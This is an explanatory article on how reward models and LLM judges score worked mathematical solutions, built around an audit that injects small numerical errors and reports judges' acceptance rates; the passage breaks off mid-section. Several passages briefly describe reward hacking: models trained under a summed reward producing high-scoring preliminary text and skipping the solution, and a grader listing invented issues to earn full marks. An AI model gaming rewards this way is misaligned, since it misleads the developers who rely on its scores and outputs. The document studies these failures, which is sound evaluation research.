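# How Reward Models and LLM Judges Respond to Small Numerical Errors in Worked Mathematical Solutions

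## How reward models and LLM judges score a worked solution

Large language models (LLMs) now solve mathematical problems by writing out the steps that lead to an answer, called a worked solution or reasoning chain. They produce far more of these than people can read, so developers leave much of the marking to other models. A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade a solution, or to accept or reject it. Developers use the resulting scores and verdicts to train new models, pick one answer from many candidates, and rank systems on benchmarks, which are standard problem sets.

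A fluent, well-organised worked solution can still contain one wrong digit. Suppose a shop has 24 boxes of 18 pencils and gives away 57 pencils. A correct solution finds how many are left in two steps, 24 × 18 = 432 and 432 − 57 = 375, and states 375 as the answer. If the solution gives 442 instead of 432, the error is easy to find with a calculator. Whether a grader's score falls depends on what the grader receives as input and how its output is converted into a single score.

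### The graders

An outcome reward model takes a problem and a whole solution as input and outputs one number. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained one to predict whether a solution was correct. The training labels usually came from an automatic check of the final answer, which misses errors in the working. A solution with a wrong intermediate value of 442 that still ends at the correct answer, 375, is labeled correct, and the model is trained on it as a correct solution.

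A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines a PRM as a function that maps a solution of k steps to k numbers between 0 and 1, one for the correctness of each step. For the pencil problem, it would output one number for the multiplication and one for the subtraction. The training labels are harder to get than for an outcome reward model. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 such marks. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, describe a cheaper method, Monte Carlo estimation, in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They had a model finish the solution eight times from a given step, and counted the step as correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer. But a model can recover from a bad step. If one of the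 eight attempts recomputes 24 × 18 and ends at 375, then "24 × 18 = 442" enters the training data as a correct step.

Most reward models of both types are classifiers that output a number and no explanation. A generative verifier first writes out a check of the solution. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a model at Google DeepMind to write such a check and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately written checks. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each with 20% off for taking both, and the solution applies the discount to a single $10. A classifier gave this solution 0.999 and the generative verifier gave it 0.0015. The gap is narrower in another example, where the solution makes an error simplifying an expression and gets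 −23/2 instead of −13. The classifier gave it 0.827 and the generative verifier gave it 0.438, which is below one half but not a firm rejection. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, apply the idea to single steps and let the model run a program as part of each check.

An LLM judge needs no special training, only a prompt, which can include extra material. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges the candidate proof, a reference proof and a grading rubric. Developers also train LLMs specifically to grade, which blurs the line between judge and reward model. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one that reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A single wrong number could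 plausibly earn either 0.5 or 0, depending on how much of the proof depends on it. Shao and colleagues also noticed that a grader could earn full marks in training by predicting the right score while listing issues that did not exist, so they added a second model to check whether the issues were real. That model's average rating of the written analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. A correct score is therefore weak evidence that a grader found the actual mistake.

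### Where the scores go

In reinforcement learning, a model generates solutions and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish outcome-level rewards, given once at the end of the response, from step-level rewards, given at the end of each step. Many developers use the simplest outcome reward, which compares the final answer with a known one. This checks the final answer reliably, but a wrong intermediate value such as 442 does not itself lower the reward. PRMs could in principle penalize such errors, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that a PRM is itself a learned model, open to bias, poor calibration and reward hacking, in which the model under training finds ways to raise its score without solving the problem.

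Graders are also used in best-of-N sampling, which generates N solutions, scores them all and keeps the top one. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, write this as choosing the y among y₁, …, y_N that maximises r(x, y), where x is the problem and r the grader's score. Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860 solutions per problem. Choosing among candidates is a different task from judging one solution alone, and *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) builds on this distinction. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so a faulty solution at 0.89 loses to a sound one at 0.90. In practice the candidates also differ in length and wording, which can easily shift a score by more than 0.01.

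Benchmarks use a mix of grading methods. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that marks short-answer competitions by extracting the final answer, so the steps don't affect the score. MathArena uses an LLM judge to test whether models go along with false research claims. For the proofs of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it used a jury of LLMs and then manually reviewed every solution, because known biases in LLM judges can make comparisons between models unreliable.

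### Five ways to get the pencils wrong

A small numerical error can occur at several points in a solution, and its location matters more than its size. The table shows the correct solution and five faulty versions of it, which are the reference cases from here on.

| Version | Multiplication | Subtraction | Stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 24 × 18 = 432 | 432 − 57 = 375 | 375 |
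| Intermediate numeric error | 24 × 18 = 442 | 442 − 57 = 375 | 375 |
| Final-answer error | 24 × 18 = 432 | 432 − 57 = 375 | 385 |
| Consistent wrong answer | 24 × 18 = 432 | 432 − 57 = 385 | 385 |
| Carried-forward error | 24 × 18 = 442 | 442 − 57 = 385 | 385 |
| Copied-number error | 24 × 16 = 384 | 384 − 57 = 327 | 327 |

The intermediate numeric error produces two false equations but leaves the final answer correct, so a grader who checks only the answer will pass the solution. With the final-answer error, the equations are all true, but the last line contradicts the line before it. A grader can find this error by comparing two numbers, without calculating anything.

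The consistent wrong answer doesn't have that contradiction, because 385 appears in both places. To catch the error, the grader has to do the subtraction or already know the answer. The carried-forward error also ends at 385, but its subtraction is correct (442 − 57 = 385) and only the multiplication is false. The copied-number error contains no false equation, because the solution uses 16 instead of 18 and the arithmetic is correct from there. The grader must compare the solution with the question to find the mistake.

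An answer key catches every version except the intermediate numeric error. A calculator applied to the written equations misses the final-answer error and the copied-number error. A grader that checks only whether the steps agree with the answer would reject the final-answer error but could pass the consistent wrong answer, the carried-forward error and the copied-number error. The pattern of scores across the versions therefore indicates what a grader is doing, which a single average accuracy figure does not.

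### Score change and acceptance rate

For graders that output a number, the natural measure is the score change, which is the altered solution's score minus the original's. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) use this definition for PRMs in *Reward Under Attack*. They expect a good PRM's score to barely change when an edit alters only the wording, and to fall sharply when an edit breaks the reasoning. For judges that output a verdict, the measure is the acceptance rate, the share of solutions the judge passes as correct. A verdict may combine several judgments. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) ran each judge three times on every solution and took the majority verdict.

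The voting rule affects the acceptance rate even when the judges stay the same. Grayzel tried several ways of combining three inexpensive judges. Requiring all three to pass a proof gave the highest precision, 0.855, meaning that human graders had also passed 85.5% of the proofs it passed. A majority vote gave the highest recall, 0.912, meaning that it passed 91.2% of the proofs that human graders had passed. Requiring unanimity lets through fewer bad proofs but rejects more good ones.

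An altered solution needs its own unaltered original as a baseline, because judges also reject some correct solutions. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of solutions that contain an intermediate numeric error. If it accepts all of the originals, the errors lowered its acceptance rate by 10 percentage points, so it detected some of them. If it accepts 90% of the originals, the errors did not change the rate, and the rejections reflect how often it rejects correct work. The second case is realistic, since the judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested accepted between 90% and 98% of the unedited solutions.

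Pairing also controls for differences between solutions. A long solution to a hard olympiad problem may score lower than a short solution to a school exercise whether or not it has been altered, and comparing the original and altered versions of each solution removes that difference. Pairing also reveals changes that averages hide. If a judge switches from accept to reject on ten solutions out of a hundred and from reject to accept on ten others, the acceptance rate stays the same even though a fifth of the verdicts changed. Taşaltı and colleagues tested for differences with a McNemar test, which uses only the solutions whose verdict changed to assess whether the changes went mostly in one direction.

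Different graders' scores do not share a scale, so a 0.2 drop from one PRM may not be equivalent to a 0.2 drop from another. The size of a drop also doesn't determine whether the verdict changes. Zhao and colleagues turn step scores into verdicts with a threshold of 0.5, so a step that falls from 0.95 to 0.60 still counts as correct, while one that falls from 0.52 to 0.48 becomes an error.

### From step scores to one score

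A PRM outputs a list of step scores, but best-of-N sampling and benchmark grading both need a single score. The rule for combining the step scores can determine whether an error shows up at all. For example, a longer version of the pencil problem might have ten steps, each scored 0.95. If someone changes a number in the fourth step, the PRM might lower that step's score to 0.40 and leave the other nine unchanged.

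| Rule | Original | Altered | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the step scores | 0.95 | 0.895 | −0.055 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Last step only | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The PRM detected the error equally well in all four rows. Taking the mean divides the 0.55 drop by the number of steps, so the same detected error would lower the score of a fifty-step solution by 0.011. Current reasoning models write long solutions, so averaging dilutes the effect of their errors on the score.

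If each step score is a probability that already takes the earlier steps into account, the product is the probability that every step is correct. Lightman and colleagues chose the product for that reason, though it did only slightly better than the minimum in their comparison, solving 78.2% of test problems against 77.6%. An error that lowers one step's score from 0.95 to 0.40 multiplies the product by about 0.42, however long the solution is. But the product also penalizes length. A flawless 25-step solution with every step at 0.95 scores 0.28, while a five-step solution with one step at 0.40 and the rest at 0.95 scores 0.33, so best-of-N sampling would keep the faulty one. The minimum has no such bias against length, but it depends only on the lowest-scoring step. If an unusual but valid step already scored 0.35, a new error scored at 0.40 would not change the minimum.

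The way step scores are turned into a solution score varies with the type of PRM. In its experiments, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum for PRMs that output other real-valued scores. Tiwari and colleagues take the minimum for a Qwen PRM, whose task is to locate the first error, and use the last-step score for the Skywork PRMs, which estimate the chance of success at each point.

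The rationale for the last-step rule is that a PRM reads all the earlier steps before it scores the last one, so that score can in principle reflect an error anywhere. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels selected better answers with the last-step score than with the product or minimum, while the opposite held for PRMs trained on labels from people or an LLM judge. A Monte Carlo score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, and by the last step that estimate covers the whole solution. If an intermediate number is wrong but the last step states the correct answer, 375, a PRM that estimates this chance should still score the last step high, so the last-step rule would not penalize the error.

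Choosing the minimum does not always solve this. The same Qwen study found that, for four widely used PRMs, the lowest-scoring step was the final one in more than 40% of responses. In those responses, the minimum is the score of the line that contains the answer.

Some scoring rules deliberately give the final answer extra weight. *PRISM* (2026) has a verifier mark each step and the final answer, then combines the marks. If the verifier judges the answer correct, the solution scores at least 0.5, and the score rises with the proportion of good steps. Otherwise, the score stays below 0.3. Assuming the score rises linearly from 0.5 to 1, one bad step in ten would lower it from 1 to 0.95. An error in the final answer would lower the same solution's score below 0.3 if the verifier caught it.

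Reinforcement learning adds another rule, the sum, because its standard formulation credits each step with the rewards that follow it. With the scores above, the sum falls from 9.5 to 8.95 when the error appears, but adding one harmless step scored 0.95 raises it to 9.90, above the error-free original. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that this kind of incentive affected training. Under the sum, models learned to produce high-scoring preliminary thinking and skip the solution, and training collapsed almost at once. When they replaced the sum with an approximation of the minimum, so that the worst step set the value of the whole response, the models performed about as well as models trained on checked final answers, in 30% as many training steps.

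## One changed number in 720 correct solutions

An LLM judge that answers only yes or no gives no step scores to combine. The most direct way to find out what it checks is to change something in a solution and record whether the verdict changes. Taşaltı and colleagues did this in September 2026 with the judge used to compute CoT-Pass@k, a published metric that counts a correct answer only if a judge also approves the reasoning.

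### A metric that relies on a judge

CoT-Pass@k builds on Pass@k, an estimate of the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions reaches the correct final answer. If a model writes n solutions to a question and c of them are correct, the estimate is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k solutions drawn at random from the n are all wrong. With 64 solutions, two of them correct, Pass@8 is 0.24 and Pass@64 is 1.

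This formula gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for CoT-Pass@k, except that c counts only solutions with the correct answer and steps that a judge approves. If the judge approves one of the two correct solutions above, CoT-Pass@8 is 0.125 and CoT-Pass@64 is still 1. If it approves neither, both are 0.

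Wen and colleagues wanted the metric for a dispute about training. Other researchers had found that a base model, given enough attempts, matches the Pass@k of a version trained on checked final answers, and had concluded that such training adds no new reasoning ability. Wen and colleagues replied that many of the base model's successes were guesses. On the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition with integer answers, the trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@k for every k up to 1,024.

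That reply depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Wen and colleagues concentrated their manual checks on questions where Pass@k was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@k was zero, so the judge had rejected every correct answer. In one question about a rhombus drawn on a hyperbola, a base model assumed that the rhombus was a square and still reached the right answer, 480. The judge correctly objected to the assumption. These checks show whether the judge's rejections are justified, but not how many faulty solutions it approved.

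The judge's prompt calls for "strong emphasis on the reasoning process" and instructs the judge to check computational accuracy step by step and identify errors "even if the final answer is correct". Calculation errors come first on its list of error types. A judge that follows these instructions and notices "24 × 18 = 442" should at least write it down. But the final yes-or-no question is whether the solution is logically sound and free of errors in reasoning, so a lenient judge could list a calculation error and still answer yes.

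### Five versions of each solution

Taşaltı and colleagues used solutions from Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, two small Alibaba models, running in thinking mode, where a model writes out long exploratory reasoning before it answers. The problems came from five benchmarks: the 2026 AIME in English, the same thirty AIME problems in Portuguese and in Turkish, the first stage of the 2026 Turkish mathematics olympiad, and Portuguese high-school exams. They randomly drew 72 solutions from each model on each benchmark, 720 in total. All had the correct final answer and were longer than 600 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

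Each solution then appeared in five versions. One was unedited, and three had the errors illustrated by the pencil problem: the intermediate numeric error, the final-answer error and the consistent wrong answer. The consistent wrong answer version replaced the correct answer's value everywhere it occurred in the solution with the same wrong number. The fifth version, the truncation error, omitted the last 25% of the steps and gave the correct final answer on a new line.

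A program, not a language model, made all the edits, so nothing else in a solution changed. Every wrong number is a near miss, made by adding or subtracting 1 or 2 (432 becomes 433), swapping two digits (432 becomes 423) or changing one digit (432 becomes 442). For the intermediate numeric error, the program randomly picked a number located 40% to 70% of the way through the solution, so that a judge could not find the error by reading only the first and last steps. It skipped numbers that also appear in the question or the answer. In the pencil problem, the edit could change 24 × 18 = 432 to 24 × 18 = 442 and leave the next line, 432 − 57 = 375, unchanged.

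Three judges each marked all 3,600 versions three times, for a total of 32,400 judgments. The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, by far the largest; Alibaba's Qwen3.6, with 35 billion parameters; and the 8-billion-parameter judge that Wen and colleagues used, which the audit calls R1-distill. All three reason before they give a verdict. In the majority vote, a judgment that ended without a verdict counted for neither side.

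The share of solutions that passed, in percent, was:

| Version | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| Intermediate numeric error | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Truncation error | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Final-answer error | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Consistent wrong answer | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

The intermediate numeric error had no measurable effect on any judge. All three accepted slightly more of the edited solutions than of the unedited ones, but the differences were well within chance (McNemar p = 1, 0.55 and 0.23). Because a weak test can miss a real effect, the interval around the difference is more informative. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the 95% interval extends no more than 1.5 percentage points either way, or about 11 of the 720 solutions. For R1-distill, it extends up to 5 points. If V4-Flash or Qwen3.6 rejected solutions because of the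 changed number, it did so very rarely.

Deleting a quarter of the working lowered scores by only 8, 6 and 3 points, although it left an obvious gap between where the argument stopped and the answer appeared. The gap itself may have caused some of that loss, so a solution that skipped the same material smoothly might lose even less.

By contrast, a wrong number at the end of the solution lowered acceptance by 75 points for V4-Flash and 64 points for Qwen3.6. These judges can evidently reject a solution over one wrong number, provided that number is the answer.

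### Checking that the steps and the answer agree

The last two rows of the table help explain how the judges found the wrong answers. The consistent wrong answer has every fault of the final-answer error, plus a false equation (432 − 57 = 385 in the pencil problem). The edit also changes the same value wherever it means something else, so a long solution could end up with several false statements.

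A judge that checked the mathematics should therefore accept the consistent wrong answer no more often than the plain final-answer error. But V4-Flash accepted 24.6% of the consistent versions against 18.1% of the plain ones, and Qwen3.6 accepted 54.2% against 34.3%. Both versions come from the same 720 solutions, and neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024 for V4-Flash, and far smaller for Qwen3.6). The extra edits improved only the agreement between the steps and the answer, so these judges were partly comparing the two.

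Agreement between a solution's steps and its answer affected Qwen3.6's verdicts more than V4-Flash's. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that it dominates both judges' verdicts. That fits Qwen3.6 well, since it passed more than half of the wrong answers once the steps supported them. It fits V4-Flash less well. Removing the contradiction raised V4-Flash's acceptance by only 6.5 points, and it still rejected three quarters of the consistent wrong answers, so it must have had another way of telling they were wrong. It could have solved the problem and compared results, or noticed the false statements near the end of the solution. Solving the problem would also explain why it missed the intermediate error, because in that version its own answer would match the stated one.

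R1-distill fits neither account. It accepted 70.6% of solutions whose stated answer contradicted their own last step, so it was not reliably comparing the steps with the answer. It also reversed the order of the two versions, accepting only 61.8% of solutions whose wrong answer was consistent with the steps, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.00017). The additional false statements in the consistent version may have made it slightly less likely to accept the solution, as they would for a weak checker that does check the steps. But R1-distill's verdicts are also erratic. Among the unedited solutions on which it gave three verdicts, it gave both yes and no on 22%, compared with 7% for V4-Flash and 2% for Qwen3.6.

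Small judges seem to be easily persuaded by worked steps. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges mark Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 grade-school word problems, first seeing only the answer and then the reasoning as well. Thirty of the answers were wrong. When Qwen3-8B itself was the judge, it accepted 12 of the 30 when it saw the answers alone and 26 when it also saw the reasoning. Thirty is a small sample, and the judge also stopped rejecting correct answers once it saw the reasoning, so its overall accuracy rose. R1-distill has the same 8-billion-parameter model in its name, and its high acceptance of wrong answers looks like the same weakness. Taşaltı and colleagues recorded R1-distill's verdicts but did not study the reasoning behind them, so the cause remains open.

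The pattern did not hold on every benchmark. On the Turkish olympiad, V4-Flash accepted the consistent wrong answer less often than the plain one, the reverse of its overall result. Acceptance of the intermediate numeric error varied less, staying within four points of the rate for unedited solutions for every judge on each of the five benchmarks.

### Bigger edits and more votes

The judges usually accepted solutions whether the wrong intermediate number was close to the correct one, such as 433 in place of 432, or far from it, such as 932. Taşaltı and colleagues sorted these errors by how the program had formed the wrong number and by how far it was from the correct one, and every judge accepted between 86% and 100% of the solutions in each category. Moving the error earlier or later within the 40–70% window changed acceptance by at most 3 percentage points.

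The size of the error did affect how often the judges accepted the consistent wrong answer. When the answer was within 1% of the correct one, Qwen3.6 accepted it 71% of the time, R1-distill 69% and V4-Flash 34%. When it was more than double the correct value, the rates fell to 26%, 49% and 9%. Changing a single digit can make an answer implausible. If 375 becomes 875, the shop has more pencils left than it started with, so a judge can reject the solution without subtracting, whereas a judge has to subtract to catch 376. Acceptance of the plain final-answer error varied much less with size, staying within 10 points across the range, as one would expect if judges were detecting it from a simple mismatch.

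The verdicts of rule-based checkers, which compare a stated answer with an answer key, can also depend on the size of an error, but more predictably. In *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), one of four such checkers rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upward, where the difference is at most 0.01%. The other three rejected all the off-by-one answers. A developer can find and fix a threshold like that. The judges' misses on intermediate numbers have no comparable threshold, because the judges did not detect the error at any edit size.

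Repeated judging was supposed to reduce mistakes. Wen and colleagues proposed three rules for combining the three verdicts on a solution: accept it if any verdict is yes, if the majority are, or if all are. Their argument for the strictest rule was that if a judge wrongly approves a faulty solution with probability p, then n independent judgments will all approve it with probability pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The audit provides a direct test, with acceptance again in percent:

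| Judge | Version | Any | Majority | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | Unedited | 96.2 | 92.9 | 89.2 |
| V4-Flash | Intermediate numeric error | 96.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3.6 | Unedited | 99.4 | 97.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3.6 | Intermediate numeric error | 99.2 | 98.2 | 81.0 |
| R1-distill | Unedited | 96.9 | 90.1 | 36.4 |
| R1-distill | Intermediate numeric error | 96.0 | 91.9 | 42.2 |

V4-Flash tended to give the same verdict each time it judged a solution, so its second and third judgments added little. Its three rates for the intermediate error imply that a single judgment approved the faulty solution about 93% of the time. Three independent judgments would all approve about 81% of these solutions, but V4-Flash's three judgments all approved 90%.

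Even fully independent votes would not have made the rule work, because voting can only enlarge an existing difference between how a judge treats sound and faulty solutions, and here there was none. Moving from the any rule to the all rule raised Qwen3.6's rejection rate by 18 percentage points, both for solutions with a changed number and for solutions with nothing wrong. Under the all rule, R1-distill accepted the faulty solutions more often than the originals, probably because 16.5% of its judgments ended without a verdict, which the all rule treats as a no.

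Requiring unanimity did help with wrong final answers. Under the all rule, V4-Flash accepted only 6.4% of them and Qwen3.6 only 7.8%. Comparing the answer with a key would catch those errors with almost no computation.

Studies of panels of different LLM judges suggest that the models miss many of the same errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) drew judgments at random from eight LLM judges on 500 competition problems and took a majority vote. Going from one judgment to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, because a third of the wrong answers had each been accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

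Under the standard formula for shared mistakes, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges on a text-labeling task, which makes them equivalent to 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Neither calculation concerns single changed numbers in long solutions. If all the judges on a panel respond to the number as V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and R1-distill did, adding more of them won't help.

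### What the judge adds to the metric

CoT-Pass@k sends the judge only solutions whose final answers are already correct, so the metric doesn't benefit from the judge's ability to reject wrong answers, the one thing V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 did well. The judge needs to separate correct answers with sound steps from correct answers with faulty ones, and the audit found little or no separation when a number was changed or steps were missing.

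The gap between Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k comes entirely from the judge. Taşaltı and colleagues measured it for two generations of models that each wrote 64 solutions per question, with Qwen3.6 as the judge. Across four benchmarks, the gap at k = 64 averaged 19.7 points for four older models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, and 4.1 points for six newer ones from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. With other judges, the older models' average gap stayed between 19.7 and 21.5 points.

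The gap shrank for two reasons. The judge approved 94.8% of the newer models' correct answers, compared with 61.6% of the older models'. The newer models also solved more questions many times each, and a question counts in full toward CoT-Pass@64 if the judge approves just one correct solution out of 64 attempts. Among questions that an older model had solved at most eight times, the judge rejected every correct solution in 80 of 116 cases. Among questions that a newer model had solved at least 33 times, it did so in 1 of 287.

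The number of correct solutions doesn't fully explain the gap between older and newer models. For questions solved only once or twice, the judge approved 23% of the older models' solutions and 66% of the newer models'. Model size doesn't explain the gap either, because it was about as large for Qwen2.5-32B as for Qwen2.5-7B.

Perhaps the newer models reason better. If their correct answers nearly always rest on sound steps, a perfect judge would approve nearly all of them too, and the gap would be just as small. The comparison between generations doesn't rule this out, but the gap can't confirm it either, because the edited solutions show that these judges would have approved the solutions just as readily if numbers in the steps had been wrong. The high rejection rate for the older models shows that the judges do respond to something in the steps. They may be responding partly to conceptual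 mistakes like the one Wen and colleagues found in the hyperbola problem, a kind of mistake the audit did not inject.

Part of the remaining gap came from unfinished judgments rather than reasoning. On thinking-mode solutions from the newer models, the average gap was 5.7 points with Google's Gemma 4 as judge and 1.4 points with Qwen3.6. Gemma 4 often ran out of tokens before giving a verdict, and those judgments did not count as approvals. When Taşaltı and colleagues counted them as approvals, 92.7% of Gemma 4's gap disappeared. That is an upper limit on the effect, since some of the unfinished judgments would have been rejections.

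The solvers' token limits affected the scores much more. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the two Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before finishing the English AIME problems, and their Pass@64 was 40.0. Quadrupling the limit raised it to 96.7. Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 were equal at both limits, on this benchmark and on the three others where the researchers raised the limit.

Taşaltı and colleagues recommend two checks for any metric of this kind. The first is for whoever proposes the judge to publish how it responds to solutions with damaged steps and correct final answers. If the judge approves these as often as the undamaged solutions, the metric provides no evidence about the steps. A few hundred solutions are enough, and in their study this check used about a sixth as many judge tokens as the comparison of model generations. The second is to report the metric next to the plain one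 it is built on, at more than one token limit and with and without thinking mode, so that readers can separate the judge's contribution from the effect of the settings.

A small gap alone could mean sound reasoning or an inattentive judge, and the injected errors are needed to distinguish the two. The hyperbola case suggests adding conceptual errors to the injected set, although these are harder to generate with a program than changed digits.

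### How far the result reaches

The main weakness of the audit is that nobody checked by hand whether the later steps depend on each edited number. The program picked numbers at random from long exploratory chains, which can include side calculations and abandoned attempts. A wrong digit in an abandoned attempt does not harm the solution. An unknown share of the 720 intermediate errors was probably harmless in this way, and a judge could reasonably let those pass.

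This weakness can explain only part of the result. If only one edit in ten had changed a number that the argument needed, and the judge had caught half of those, acceptance would have fallen by about 5 points. For V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, the data rule out a fall of more than 1.5 points. Harmless edits alone could explain the result only if nearly all the edits were harmless. The comparison between the final-answer error and the consistent wrong answer does not have this problem, since both end in a wrong answer that any judge should reject.

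A more basic limitation is that the audit's errors look more like typing mistakes than miscalculations, because the later steps still use the right value. When a model miscalculates, it usually carries the wrong value into later steps. The audit contains no carried-forward or copied-number errors, so it provides little evidence of how judges treat them.

The solutions were also very long. The median was 3,700 tokens on the Portuguese exams and between 12,000 and 24,000 on the other benchmarks, while each judgment was limited to 20,480 tokens for reasoning and verdict together. On the longest solutions, a judge could not have written out a check of every line. But the judges also missed the changed number on the Portuguese exams, where the limit was several times the length of the typical solution, so length is not the whole explanation. Even those solutions are far longer than the two lines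 of the pencil problem, and the result may not apply to short textbook-style working.

All 720 solutions came from two models in the same family, so the judges saw a single style of reasoning. Posing the problems in three languages broadens the evidence less than it seems to, because the models solved the Turkish and Portuguese problems in English or in a mixture of languages. On the AIME problems, which were the same in all three languages, the judges behaved similarly across languages.

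The judges were small or mid-sized by late-2026 standards, and none was a leading lab's flagship. A stronger judge might do better, but Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, found that even frontier models graded 17% to 48% of flawed solutions with valid answers as flawless.

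## Correct answers with faulty steps

Larger judges also accept solutions with faulty steps, although the best evidence concerns faults other than wrong numbers. Sun and colleagues tested nine reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on 1,001 worked solutions that reach a valid answer by flawed reasoning. They also had the models solve the original problems to check that they could do the mathematics.

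### Flaws without a wrong number

Sun and colleagues started with correct solutions to grade-school word problems and harder competition problems, then damaged them in four ways. In the pencil problem, a missing premise would mean the question no longer mentions the 57 pencils, while the solution still subtracts them. Shuffled reasoning would put the subtraction before the multiplication. Missing reasoning would drop the subtraction and go straight from 432 to 375. For circular reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote solutions as confident prose that asserts the answer without deriving it. Each type makes up about a quarter of the set, and the researchers checked every solution by hand.

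None of these edits changes a number, and the remaining equations are arithmetically correct, so the solutions test whether a judge follows an argument rather than whether it checks arithmetic. Arithmetic slips appear only in the control solutions with wrong answers, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote and which could contain any kind of mistake. One of these miscalculates 18,000 − 3,000 as 12,000 and carries the error forward by correctly dividing 12,000 by 6. Sun and colleagues give no separate results for arithmetic slips.

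The judges graded each solution from 0 to 3, where 3 means no flaws. The table shows how often five of them gave a 3 to a flawed solution with a correct answer.

| Judge | Full marks (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT o1 | 74.8 |
| GPT 5 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6 |

GPT 5.4, GPT 6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell between Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek R1. All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the undamaged solutions and to at most 2.6% of the main control solutions, whose answers were wrong. Their grading seemed excellent except when a solution reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

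People showed a much smaller gap between solving and grading than the models did. Sun and colleagues recruited 195 US adults, who solved 80.8% of their problems and graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly. The comparison is somewhat limited because the participants saw only grade-school problems, on which the models also graded better.

The judges caught most of the circular solutions, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps, where the human graders were also close to chance. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then states that the stops are 25 miles apart without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the gap, attributed it to mental arithmetic, and gave full marks. Many teachers would do the same. The grading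 prompt lists logical leaps as significant errors, so the judges did not follow their instructions, but some of the measured failure is a disagreement about how much a student must write down.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight judges had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the steps unchanged. The judges then rejected 50.5% (Qwen3-4B) to 87.3% (Qwen3-235B) of the solutions. These rejections don't mean the judges had found the original flaw. In a related example, GPT-oss-20B reversed its verdict on an empty argument about an algebraic expression, citing a coefficient in the answer that was 22 instead of 21.

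### When the answer hides the effect of the steps

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that these judges did not read the steps. Garcia examined corruption studies, in which researchers replace some steps of a worked solution with wrong ones, show the result to a model and ask it for the answer. If accuracy drops, they infer that the model relied on those steps.

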